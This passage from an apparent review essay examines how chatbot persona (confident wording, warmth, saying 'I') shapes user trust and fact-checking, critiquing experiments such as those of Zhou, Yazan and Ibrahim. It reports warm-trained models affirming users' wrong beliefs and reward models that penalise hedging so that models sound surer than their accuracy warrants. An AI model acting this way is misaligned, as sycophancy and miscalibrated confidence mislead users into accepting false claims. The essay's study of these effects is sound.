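People could not plausibly be that sensitive to a twentieth of a scale. The model estimates 18 coefficients from 57 people, only 19 of whom opened a link, so its results probably reflect the habits of a few individuals. The reversal for low health literacy comes from the same models and is based on 17 people split between two personas.

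The reversal is still worth testing again, because the researchers' explanation is sensible. Some participants found the scientific chatbot hard to follow and may have opened the sources to understand it. If so, jargon would lead users to check claims, or at least to read more, while certainty might have the opposite effect. This experiment couldn't separate the effects of jargon and certainty. The scientific persona also wasn't consistently more certain than the friendly one. It wrote that too much caffeine "may elevate heart rate and blood pressure", whereas the friendly one wrote that it "actually increases the risk of heart disease".

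### Confidence as a shortcut

Research on human advisers better isolates the effect of certainty. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated estimates, and the other gave estimates that were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had more often been right about whether a stock would rise. Price and Stone attributed these results to the confidence heuristic, the shortcut of judging speakers' knowledge by their confidence.

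People's preference for confident speakers can reverse once they see one make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney and others, 2007) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript. Jarrett (2007) reported in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that a witness who was absolutely sure seemed more credible than one who admitted doubt. But students who read a version in which the witness got the time of an event wrong by an hour and a half found the confident witness less credible. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident. They preferred the confident one at first, but preferred the doubtful one after learning that both had made an unrelated mistake.

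MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they learn how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts. This is more reasonable than blindly following whoever sounds surest, but it gives little protection when people never find out whether the speaker was right, as may happen when someone asks an assistant about cholesterol.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much feedback on an adviser's accuracy matters. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then revised their guesses after hearing from an adviser. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. With this free feedback, confidence helped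 accurate advisers, but advisers who were confident and wrong were rated low in credibility.

In the second study, feedback was unavailable or had to be bought, and confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser, the less interest participants had in buying data on the adviser's past performance. This is close to premise 3, because confidence made people do less to find out whether to believe the adviser. But the study measured interest in the adviser's record, not in a second opinion on the weight in the photograph, and someone who skips a chatbot's accuracy statistics might still look up its answer.

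How people express confidence also matters. In five experiments, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner, such as voice and posture. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. After their performance turned out to be poor, those who had stated their confidence made a worse impression than cautious people. Those who had only shown it still made a better one, unless their manner clearly referred to a specific claim that proved false. The researchers attribute this difference to a confident manner being deniable, since nobody can tell from a loud voice whether the speaker is 70% or 95% sure.

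In a text chat, an expert's vocabulary and a brisk, unhedged style may convey confidence the way posture does in person. If so, users would judge an assistant more harshly for an error if it had said "I'm 100% certain" than if it had made the same error in the style of a medical textbook. This is a guess based on research on people, but a chatbot experiment could test it fairly easily.

### Confident chatbots

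Experiments from 2024 found that people respond to a chatbot's certainty much as they do to a person's. According to Degachi and colleagues' summary, Metzger and colleagues found that a chatbot's assertiveness affected trust but disclaimers about its limitations did not.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw a hard question about a capital city and only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after confident openings and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after doubtful ones. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as confident ones, so an assistant doesn't need to claim certainty for users to rely on it, as long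 as it expresses no doubt.

Nobody in the game actually looked anything up, so this doesn't directly show that confidence stops people from checking. In later versions that kept score, relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong, while choosing to look it up scored zero and took no effort. A sensible player would therefore rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. The choice measures what people believe about the answer, but doesn't show whether they would spend two minutes on a search. The first experiment also hid the answer itself, leaving participants only the wording to judge, so the effect it found is probably larger than it would be in a normal chat.

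The scored versions lasted 50 rounds, with feedback after each. When Marvin sounded confident only when right and doubtful only when wrong, players made the best choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds. They relied on 73% of those wrong answers, and even in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again, they made the best choice only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five doubtful but correct answers recovered to 98%. Overconfidence therefore continued to hurt players' choices after the errors stopped, perhaps because players no longer knew what Marvin's wording meant.

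Zhou, Hwang and colleagues reused the game in *REL-A.I.* (2024) and found that the same wording had different effects in different settings. People relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" about 5 percentage points more often when the agent was otherwise doubtful than when it was otherwise certain. They relied on confident openings for 90% of mathematics questions but 83% of law questions. Perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth or human-likeness. Participants never saw a complete answer from either agent, but they rated the more confident one 3.35 for competence on a five-point scale and the more doubtful one 2.45, which suggests that perceived competence is partly a matter of style. They were also more willing to play again with the confident agent (74% against 40%), which gives companies a reason to prefer it.

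Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who saw language models' explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, especially when the explanations were longer. Matching the style of the explanation to the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation and helped users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The wording of the doubt may also matter. *REL-A.I.* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on medical answers with first-person hedges than on those with impersonal ones.

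### Whether confident wording tracks accuracy

Relying on confident wording is a mistake only if the wording is a poor guide to accuracy, and in 2023 it was a weak one. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they expressed doubt. If Marvin had been right that often, players who trusted its confident answers would have earned an average of 0.06 points per question, out of a possible 1.

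Training probably contributed to this. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, often through a "reward model" that learns to predict those ratings. One reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The people whose ratings trained it disliked expressions of doubt but showed no preference for expressions of certainty. A model trained this way would learn to leave out expressions of doubt, and Marvin's players read plain answers as confident.

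Models have improved greatly since then and make fewer errors, but their hedges are still hard to interpret, as Liu and Cohan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. If 8 of 10 did not contradict it, the model's internal confidence was 80%. For each phrase, such as "it is likely", they then averaged the internal confidence of all the sentences that contained it.

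The averages for different phrases were close together, typically varying within a set of questions by about 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who assumes a big difference between "perhaps" and "very likely" may therefore be mistaken. Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

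Phrases also changed their meaning with the difficulty of the task. For GPT-5, the internal confidence behind a given phrase had a correlation of 0.63 with the model's accuracy on that set of questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was only 0.07. To use invented figures, "probably" from GPT-5 might signal 90% confidence on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Users who don't know how hard their question is for the model can't tell which level of confidence the word signals.

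A model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as fully confident, so this kind of internal confidence does not measure accuracy. Liu and Cohan also told the models to hedge when uncertain, which a commercial assistant may not do unprompted. Still, correct answers tended to use phrases associated with higher internal confidence. Confident wording is therefore somewhat informative, but less than the range of phrases suggests.

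### Right and wrong answers in a doctor's voice

Suppose two people each read a reply from the scientific chatbot in the coffee experiment. Both replies cite the same dietitian and explain in the same measured tone what too much caffeine may do to the heart. The first correctly puts the limit at 400 mg a day, and the second puts it at 600. Neither reader knows the subject, and both accept the figure without checking. By the definition used so far, only the second reader has overrelied on the assistant, although both made the same decision for the same reason and the first just happened to get the correct figure.

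A style is evidence for an answer only if the assistant uses it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this style if the answer is right ÷ chance of this style if it is wrong)

If an assistant answers every medical question in a doctor's voice, that style is equally common in right and wrong answers, so it should not change a user's confidence. For the invented user in the previous section, the expert persona raised confidence from 75% to 92%, or from odds of 3 to 11.5. That increase would be justified if the expert style were almost four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. The ratio may well be that high among people, who find an expert manner hard to fake.

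An assistant can vary how certain it sounds from one answer to the next, so its wording can indicate which answers are more likely to be right. In the 2023 data from Zhou and colleagues, the odds of a right answer were 2.4 times as high after confident wording as after doubtful wording. A role or vocabulary that stays fixed throughout a conversation can't distinguish answers in this way.

Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to raise agreement and lower accuracy, but the same reasoning shows a problem with these predictions. Each participant read two correct replies and one false one, so a style that made people 12 percentage points more likely to agree with every reply would have raised their accuracy by an average of 4 points. Both predictions could come true only if the style increased agreement with the false reply by more than it increased agreement with the two correct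 replies combined. The researchers compared overall agreement, which can't show whether this happened. Separate agreement figures for correct and false replies would, and so would separate counts of source visits. The sources were accurate, so the reader given the wrong caffeine limit could have discovered the error by checking them, but the chatbot's manner gave that reader no more reason to check than the reader given the correct limit.

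## Warm and friendly style

According to the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology, people judge one another largely on warmth, or whether someone means well, and competence, or whether they know the subject. A friendly manner suggests the first and an expert manner the second. People may question a friend less closely than a stranger, and the worry is that they also question a friendly chatbot less closely.

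### Warmth, flattery and sycophancy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions, and sycophancy as output that affirms a user's beliefs, whether or not they are correct. Flattery is praise for the user. An assistant can show any of these without the others.

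Suppose a user asks which non-primate was the first to recognise itself in a mirror, and adds that it was probably the elephant. The user is wrong, because bottlenose dolphins passed the test in a study from 2001 and Asian elephants in one from 2006.

| Answer | Warm | Flattering | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants do pass the test, but dolphins got there first 😊 Happy to tell you more! | Yes | No | No |
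| Dolphins. Your question was unusually perceptive. | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Correct. Elephants were first. | No | No | Yes |

Only the sycophantic answer gets the animal wrong. Sycophancy counts as content because it changes the claim, while warmth and flattery are mostly style.

Experiments often mix warmth with other traits. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* says "Amazing question!", which is flattery. To confirm that this chatbot seemed warmer, Yazan and colleagues asked whether its answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic, although people can be enthusiastic without being kind. The training examples that Ibrahim and colleagues used for warmth included empathy, informal wording and "validating language", which is close to sycophancy. The "effect of warmth" in these studies is therefore the combined effect of several traits, and the combination differs from one study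 to the next.

### A warm chatbot beside a search button

*The Decision to Verify* measured both agreement and checking. Yazan and colleagues analysed data from 199 people, who each answered six four-option multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot's answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Each participant saw either the warm chatbot or the neutral one.

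The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. One was the mirror question, for which the chatbot's wrong answer was elephants. Another asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. They could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. They knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they opened, which may have made them check more than usual.

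The table shows the estimated effects of the warm chatbot compared with the neutral one. The coefficients are differences in log odds, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 0.33 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreed when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 0.35 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.30 | 0.7 | .347 |
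| Opened an ordinary website | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.6 | .502 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 0.77 | 1.3 | .751 |

The first row implies that a participant with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. That would be a large effect from adding an emoji and some praise.

Yazan and colleagues think that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when conflicting sources leave them unsure, and that people don't notice this. They point out that the effect was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong. But the coefficients for right and wrong answers differ by only 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.5, so there is no good evidence that warmth works differently on wrong answers. The simpler reading is that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it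 was right or wrong, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance.

The evidence that people didn't notice the chatbot's warmth is also weak. Only seven participants mentioned it when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Since each participant saw only one style, most had nothing to compare it with. Four of the seven saw the chatbot's cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

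People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, but this did not clearly make them less accurate. Each question had four options, so some of the people who agreed because the chatbot was warm might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

The agreement result could also be luck. Yazan and colleagues report the effect of warmth in nine statistical models, and only the agreement result has a p-value below .05. If warmth did nothing and the nine tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value of .03 or less about 24% of the time. The tests overlap, so that figure is only approximate. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement, but the result still needs to be replicated.

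### What the browsing log can rule out

The 95% interval around −0.59 runs from about a tenth of the odds of opening an ordinary website to about three times the odds.

These odds ratios apply to an individual with given habits. The effect on the average is smaller because 82 people opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none, and even a large change in the odds would barely affect many of them. Overall, participants opened an ordinary website for about 55% of questions. If that was the rate with the neutral chatbot, a rough conversion puts the rate with the warm one anywhere between 40% and 60%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a fall from 55% to 40%, which would strongly support premise 3, that persona makes users check less.

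Another problem is that Yazan and colleagues measured trust in chatbots after the six questions, when the chatbot's warmth could already have changed it. They treat this trust as something participants brought with them and control for it in every model. The agreement models also control for how confident participants were in each answer and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and participants rated both after reading the chatbot's answer.

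Suppose the warm chatbot makes some sceptics more trusting. A model that controls for trust then compares them with people in the neutral group who were moderately trusting all along. These two kinds of people may check at different rates whatever the chatbot's style, so the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Controlling for trust also removes any effect that warmth has on checking through trust, which is the effect the argument is about. The bias could go in either direction. Comparing the two groups without controlling for trust would avoid it, as would measuring trust before the first question.

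The two chatbots' claims matched only in their opening answers. About 40% of participants sent at least one message of their own, and a model replied live, with the instruction "You are a warm, friendly assistant" for one chatbot and without it for the other. That instruction may have changed what the chatbot claimed as well as how it sounded.

### A friendly case against the experts

*Personalized to Persuade*, the same researchers' experiment on flood defences for a fictional city, had different results. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 and decided whether to approve the experts' recommended budget, both before and after the assistant argued against the experts. Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's warmth (greetings, praise and emojis) and, separately, whether it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

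| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The first two rows are the closest match to *The Decision to Verify*, whose chatbots didn't tailor their answers. In those rows, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive after adjusting for differences between participants (p = .022). With tailoring, warmth seemed to make it slightly more persuasive, but the difference was too small to detect reliably. Averaged over both versions, the effect of warmth was −1.9 points (95% interval −6.5 to 2.8). The evidence that friendliness puts people off comes from only one pair of groups, so it doesn't support a general conclusion.

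The decisions are more informative. Among people who initially approved the budget, 57.0% of those with a warm assistant changed their minds, as did 57.1% of those with a neutral one. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points. In the other experiment, warmth seemed to double the odds for wrong answers. Doubling the odds here would have raised the warm group's figure to about 73%, so an effect that large is unlikely in this task. Yazan and colleagues also detected no difference in how much participants trusted the assistants.

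The two experiments do not directly contradict each other. The flood budget had no correct answer, so participants could not overrely on the assistant in the narrow sense of accepting a wrong one, and they could not look up facts about the city because it was invented. The task was also more formal than a quiz about animals. The researchers cite Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef (2018), who found that smiling emoticons in formal settings make people seem less competent without making them seem warmer. If that explains the result, friendliness may add credibility in a casual exchange and reduce it in a serious one. Nobody has yet tested the same warm style on both casual and serious questions, with right and wrong answers to each.

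Although the warm style was carefully prepared, it also made the answers easier to read. Once the researchers accounted for readability, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant.

### Friendliness and rated credibility

Studies that ask people for ratings find a clearer benefit from warmth, but mostly when warm chatbots are compared with unfriendly ones. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed chatbots to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and, separately, of competence. Fifty-eight people, most of them young, talked to all nine combinations and rated each on 7-point scales.

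Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised rated trust by 0.6 points, while the same change in competence raised it by 2.3. Nearly all the gain from warmth came between minimal and medium, with no detectable difference beyond that. This suggests that commercial assistants would gain little trust by being friendlier, since participants in both experiments by Yazan and colleagues found even the neutral versions fairly warm.

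The two impressions also affected each other. More competent chatbots seemed about a point warmer, and warmer ones seemed 0.4 points more competent. So a friendly manner might make an assistant seem more knowledgeable, as premise 1 requires, but only a little. These chatbots wrote their own replies, so the warm and cold ones may also have given different information.

*Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) separated two traits that people often call friendliness. Agreeable people are kind and cooperative, while extraverted people are outgoing and energetic. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite answers about visiting Iceland, cooking spaghetti and a film's plot so that each showed a high or low level of one personality trait. Then 190 people read screenshots and rated how credible the information was on a 7-point scale.

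| Trait | Credibility when low | Credibility when high |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.81 | 4.83 |
| Extraversion | 5.34 | 4.71 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.85 | 5.57 |

Agreeableness raised credibility and extraversion lowered it, although the researchers had expected both to raise it. "Amazing question!" and a row of emojis express enthusiasm at least as much as kindness, so a warm chatbot could gain credibility by seeming agreeable and lose it by seeming extraverted. This might help explain why results on warmth are so inconsistent.

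The result for agreeableness may reflect the effect of rudeness more than that of friendliness. The disagreeable chatbot was detached and sceptical, and described the film as "a lesson in why it's not a waste to care about old myths". It had the lowest score of all, while the agreeable version scored 4.83, no higher than most of the versions written to show other traits. Byeon and colleagues included unaltered answers, but participants did not consistently place the personality of those answers between the high and low versions, so the main comparison was between the two extremes. As with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, it's unclear how much of the difference came from the trusted source gaining trust and how much from the other losing it.

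The answers also differed in content. The conscientious ones averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141, and the conscientious recipe offered alternative ingredients, so readers who found it more complete were right.

The evidence on extraversion conflicts. Yazan and colleagues cite *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025), in which people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more even though its guidance was worse. This is worrying, but the finding concerns extraversion and trust, and Yazan and colleagues describe it too loosely as a finding about warmth.

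Higher ratings may not change what people do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Genç and colleagues in which a chatbot's personality affected how trustworthy and competent it seemed to people, but not how much they donated to charity. In the paper's own experiment, 240 people ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. The AI matched its tone, punctuation, hedging and length to the user's personality for half of the participants, and wrote plainly in a flat tone for the rest.

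Participants noticed the matching, but it had no reliable effect on their rankings and no detectable effect on their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, likeability or correctness. Content did affect their rankings. When the AI connected the same evidence to the user's job, income and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise. Ratings of the AI again barely changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected this influence.

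The experiment is only indirect evidence about warmth, because it matched the AI's style to the user's, and a reserved user presumably got a reserved AI. But it shows that a large, noticeable change in manner can leave decisions largely unchanged.

### How training for warmth changes the answers

Making an assistant friendlier requires training the model or giving it new instructions, and either might change its claims. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, with instructions to keep its meaning and accuracy. They then trained the models on the rewritten responses and asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

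The warm versions made more mistakes, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives an example on its project page (2026). Most models say the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

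The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. But the gap between warm and original models widened when users added certain remarks to their questions.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
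| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A warm model's extra errors when users express wrong beliefs are sycophancy, and this could affect whether users check its claims. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Elsweiler and colleagues (2025) in which people tended not to fact-check results that confirmed what they already believed. If this is right, a warm model makes many of its extra errors where users are least likely to check. Nobody has tested with real users whether warmth reduces checking in this way, and experiments that show everyone the same prepared answer can't test it.

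Several controls suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and unemotional. Across tests, these cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. The exception was the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test.

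The cause is uncertain. People who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit from human text may pick up the other. This would fit the proposal by Marks and colleagues that training a model on one narrow behaviour shifts the rest of its character.

Prompting a model to be warm, without training it, also made it less accurate in some tests, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training. So the problem could affect companies that only write instructions for someone else's model. Developers of the largest assistants use more elaborate training than this study did, and may have found ways to keep a friendly model accurate. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement.

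### Two ways warmth could spread false claims

Premise 4 requires the effect of persona to be separate from the effect of content. The two are not separate in a model trained for warmth, because the training changes what the model says as well as its style, and the change in content could matter more.

Suppose a neutral assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and users accept 60% of the false ones. The table takes the average rise in errors from Ibrahim and colleagues and the doubling of the odds of agreement from *The Decision to Verify*. The other numbers are invented.

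| Assistant | False claims made | Share accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Warm style, same claims | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Less accurate claims, neutral style | 174 | 60% | 104 |
| Warm style and less accurate claims | 174 | 75% | 131 |

Warm style alone adds 15 accepted errors, and the loss of accuracy alone adds 44. The first figure is probably too high, since it is based on the doubling, which was the largest effect of style in two experiments. The second may also be too high, because everyday questions are often easier than the ones in these tests.

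Making such an assistant less warm could therefore protect users even if its tone had no effect on how they treat its claims. The change need not make it less accurate, since cold training generally didn't have that effect on the models. But this would be an argument for more accurate assistants, and it would hold even if premises 2 and 3 were false.

The extra errors that come from training a model to be warm also affect how researchers should read comparisons between assistants. An experiment with prepared answers leaves out these errors and so understates the harm from a warm assistant. A comparison of two commercial assistants includes them, but researchers can't tell from it whether users accepted more false claims because of the friendly tone or because there were more false claims to accept. To separate the two causes, researchers would need four groups and a log of what users checked.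 Each group would see answers from either the original model or the warm-trained one, rewritten in either a warm or a neutral style.

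## Saying "I" and other human-like features

An assistant can seem human without being warm. It may call itself "I", have a name, speak aloud, or show three dots as if someone were typing. Critics object most to the pronoun, because it suggests that someone is behind the words.

### The case against "I"

In a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill, excerpted on FlowingData, computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea". In 2023 Shneiderman saw ChatGPT refuse a request with "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He thought the reply should "clarify responsibility" and suggested it say that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 "so that it does not respond to requests like this one".

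The Common Reader's essay *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* calls the chatbot's use of the first person "misleading, even deceptive". *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) includes the narrower charge that simulated empathy deceives people when it invites them to treat it as genuine concern. *Robert: Humanlike chatbots are good for business, but risky for users* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan worries that users will become dependent on human-like chatbots, which he says is "good for business". *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people trust chatbots partly because of their conversational form, which can hide uncertainty and errors.

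Only the argument about conversational form predicts that users will check less. A chatbot could deceive people about what it is, or blur who is responsible for a refusal, even if they checked everything it told them. So experiments on trust and checking can't refute the whole case against "I".

Shneiderman's proposed reply also changes more than the pronoun. It drops the apology, names the company and gives a reason for the refusal. By the rule of thumb in the first section, the company's name and the reason are content. If users reacted differently to this reply, removing "I" might have played no part.

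### Features and impressions

Designers can give a program features such as a pronoun, a name or a voice. Users anthropomorphize the program when they respond to such features by attributing human traits to it. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cues that designers supply from the mind that users may or may not project onto the system. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) points out that two people can find the same interface human-like to different degrees. According to one psychological theory, they differ because people anthropomorphize more when what they know about humans seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they want to predict what it will do, and when they want company.

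The effect of one human-like feature can also depend on others. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes experiments in which non-verbal cues, such as typing indicators and delayed replies, made a chatbot seem less human by themselves but more human when it also had a name or a conversational style. Perhaps users interpret a delay as thinking, rather than slow software, when the chatbot already seems like a person.

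Some human-like behaviour lowers trust instead of raising it. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between users and chatbots. In most of them, the chatbot showed one companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, using terms of endearment or claiming to have emotions. People in the US, UK, India and Nigeria rated the transcripts. Companion-like behaviour made the chatbots seem less likeable, less trustworthy and less human. However, the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and endearments may be more off-putting to a bystander than to the person receiving them.

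Critics argue that features such as saying "I" make an assistant seem human, that this impression raises users' trust, and that users who trust the assistant check its claims less. Each of these steps could fail, so it matters which ones an experiment measured.

### "I" against "the system"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues reported what they believed was the first experiment to vary two such language cues in a chatbot and measure several kinds of trust. Earlier researchers had, for example, compared "I think" with "ShapeBot thinks" and found that the wording affected how much people relied on an AI system.

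The 2,165 participants, all adults in the US, clicked a button to ask 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, and the others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Participants rated how accurate each answer was and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the system as a whole.

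| Outcome | "I" instead of "the system" | Speech added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed human-like | No detectable effect | Higher |
| Overall trustworthiness | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Accuracy of the answers | No overall effect | Higher |
| Intention to validate | No overall effect | No overall effect |

The result on validation is fairly precise. If a participant had a 50% chance of answering "yes" when asked whether they would validate an answer from "the system", the 95% interval implies a chance of about 45% to 52% for an answer that used "I". The topic mattered far more, with the odds of a stronger intention to validate over three times as high for medication as for travel.

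Saying "I" did have small effects on some topics. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. These effects changed the odds of a higher rating by only about 10%. The evidence for the effects on accuracy ratings is also weaker than it looks, because the standard errors in that model are implausibly small. The standard error for speech is 0.004, compared with 0.03 for risk ratings and 0.04 for validation ratings from the same participants. With standard errors of 0.03 or 0.04, speech would still have a significant effect on accuracy ratings, but the effects of "I" for medication and careers would be borderline.

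Cohn and colleagues nonetheless advised designers to consider alternatives to "I". Their experiment was a weak test of the pronoun, because "I" appeared once per answer, in an opening that participants saw 20 times and could easily ignore. "The system" also had some human-like features, since its replies came in a speech bubble after a second and a half of "…". An assistant that writes "I think", "I remember" and "I'd be careful here" throughout a conversation might have a larger effect.

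Speech had a clearer but still small effect. A participant with a 50% chance of rating an answer at least "mostly accurate" after reading it would have had about a 55% chance after also hearing it. The increase may have little to do with sounding human, because participants who heard an answer as well as reading it took it in twice. Hearing the answers did not make participants any less likely to say they would validate them.

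### When "I" comes with doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the study of medical answers that *REL-A.I.* cited, measured participants' agreement with the AI and their accuracy, as well as their opinions. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from a real Microsoft product and were correct for half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another group, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The figures below are estimates from a statistical model and include the AI's unhedged answers.

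| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Said they had searched the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

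Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. By this measure, first-person hedges reduced overreliance from 67% to 52%, with no sign of more underreliance. The hedges were unrelated to whether the AI was right, so participants must have gained by becoming more careful rather than by learning which answers to doubt. Even with the hedges, they did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who never saw its answers.

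The version that hedged with "I" produced the least agreement, which is evidence against the view that "I" always makes users less careful. Participants also rated it no more human-like than the others (3.00 out of 5, against 3.07 without hedges and 3.13 with impersonal hedges). Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person strengthens whatever message it carries. If so, it would make a warning more effective and an unjustified assurance more harmful.

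Participants' explanations suggest how "I" might strengthen a warning. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. People in the impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicted. A user has more reason to try another source if the problem lies with the assistant than if nobody knows the answer.

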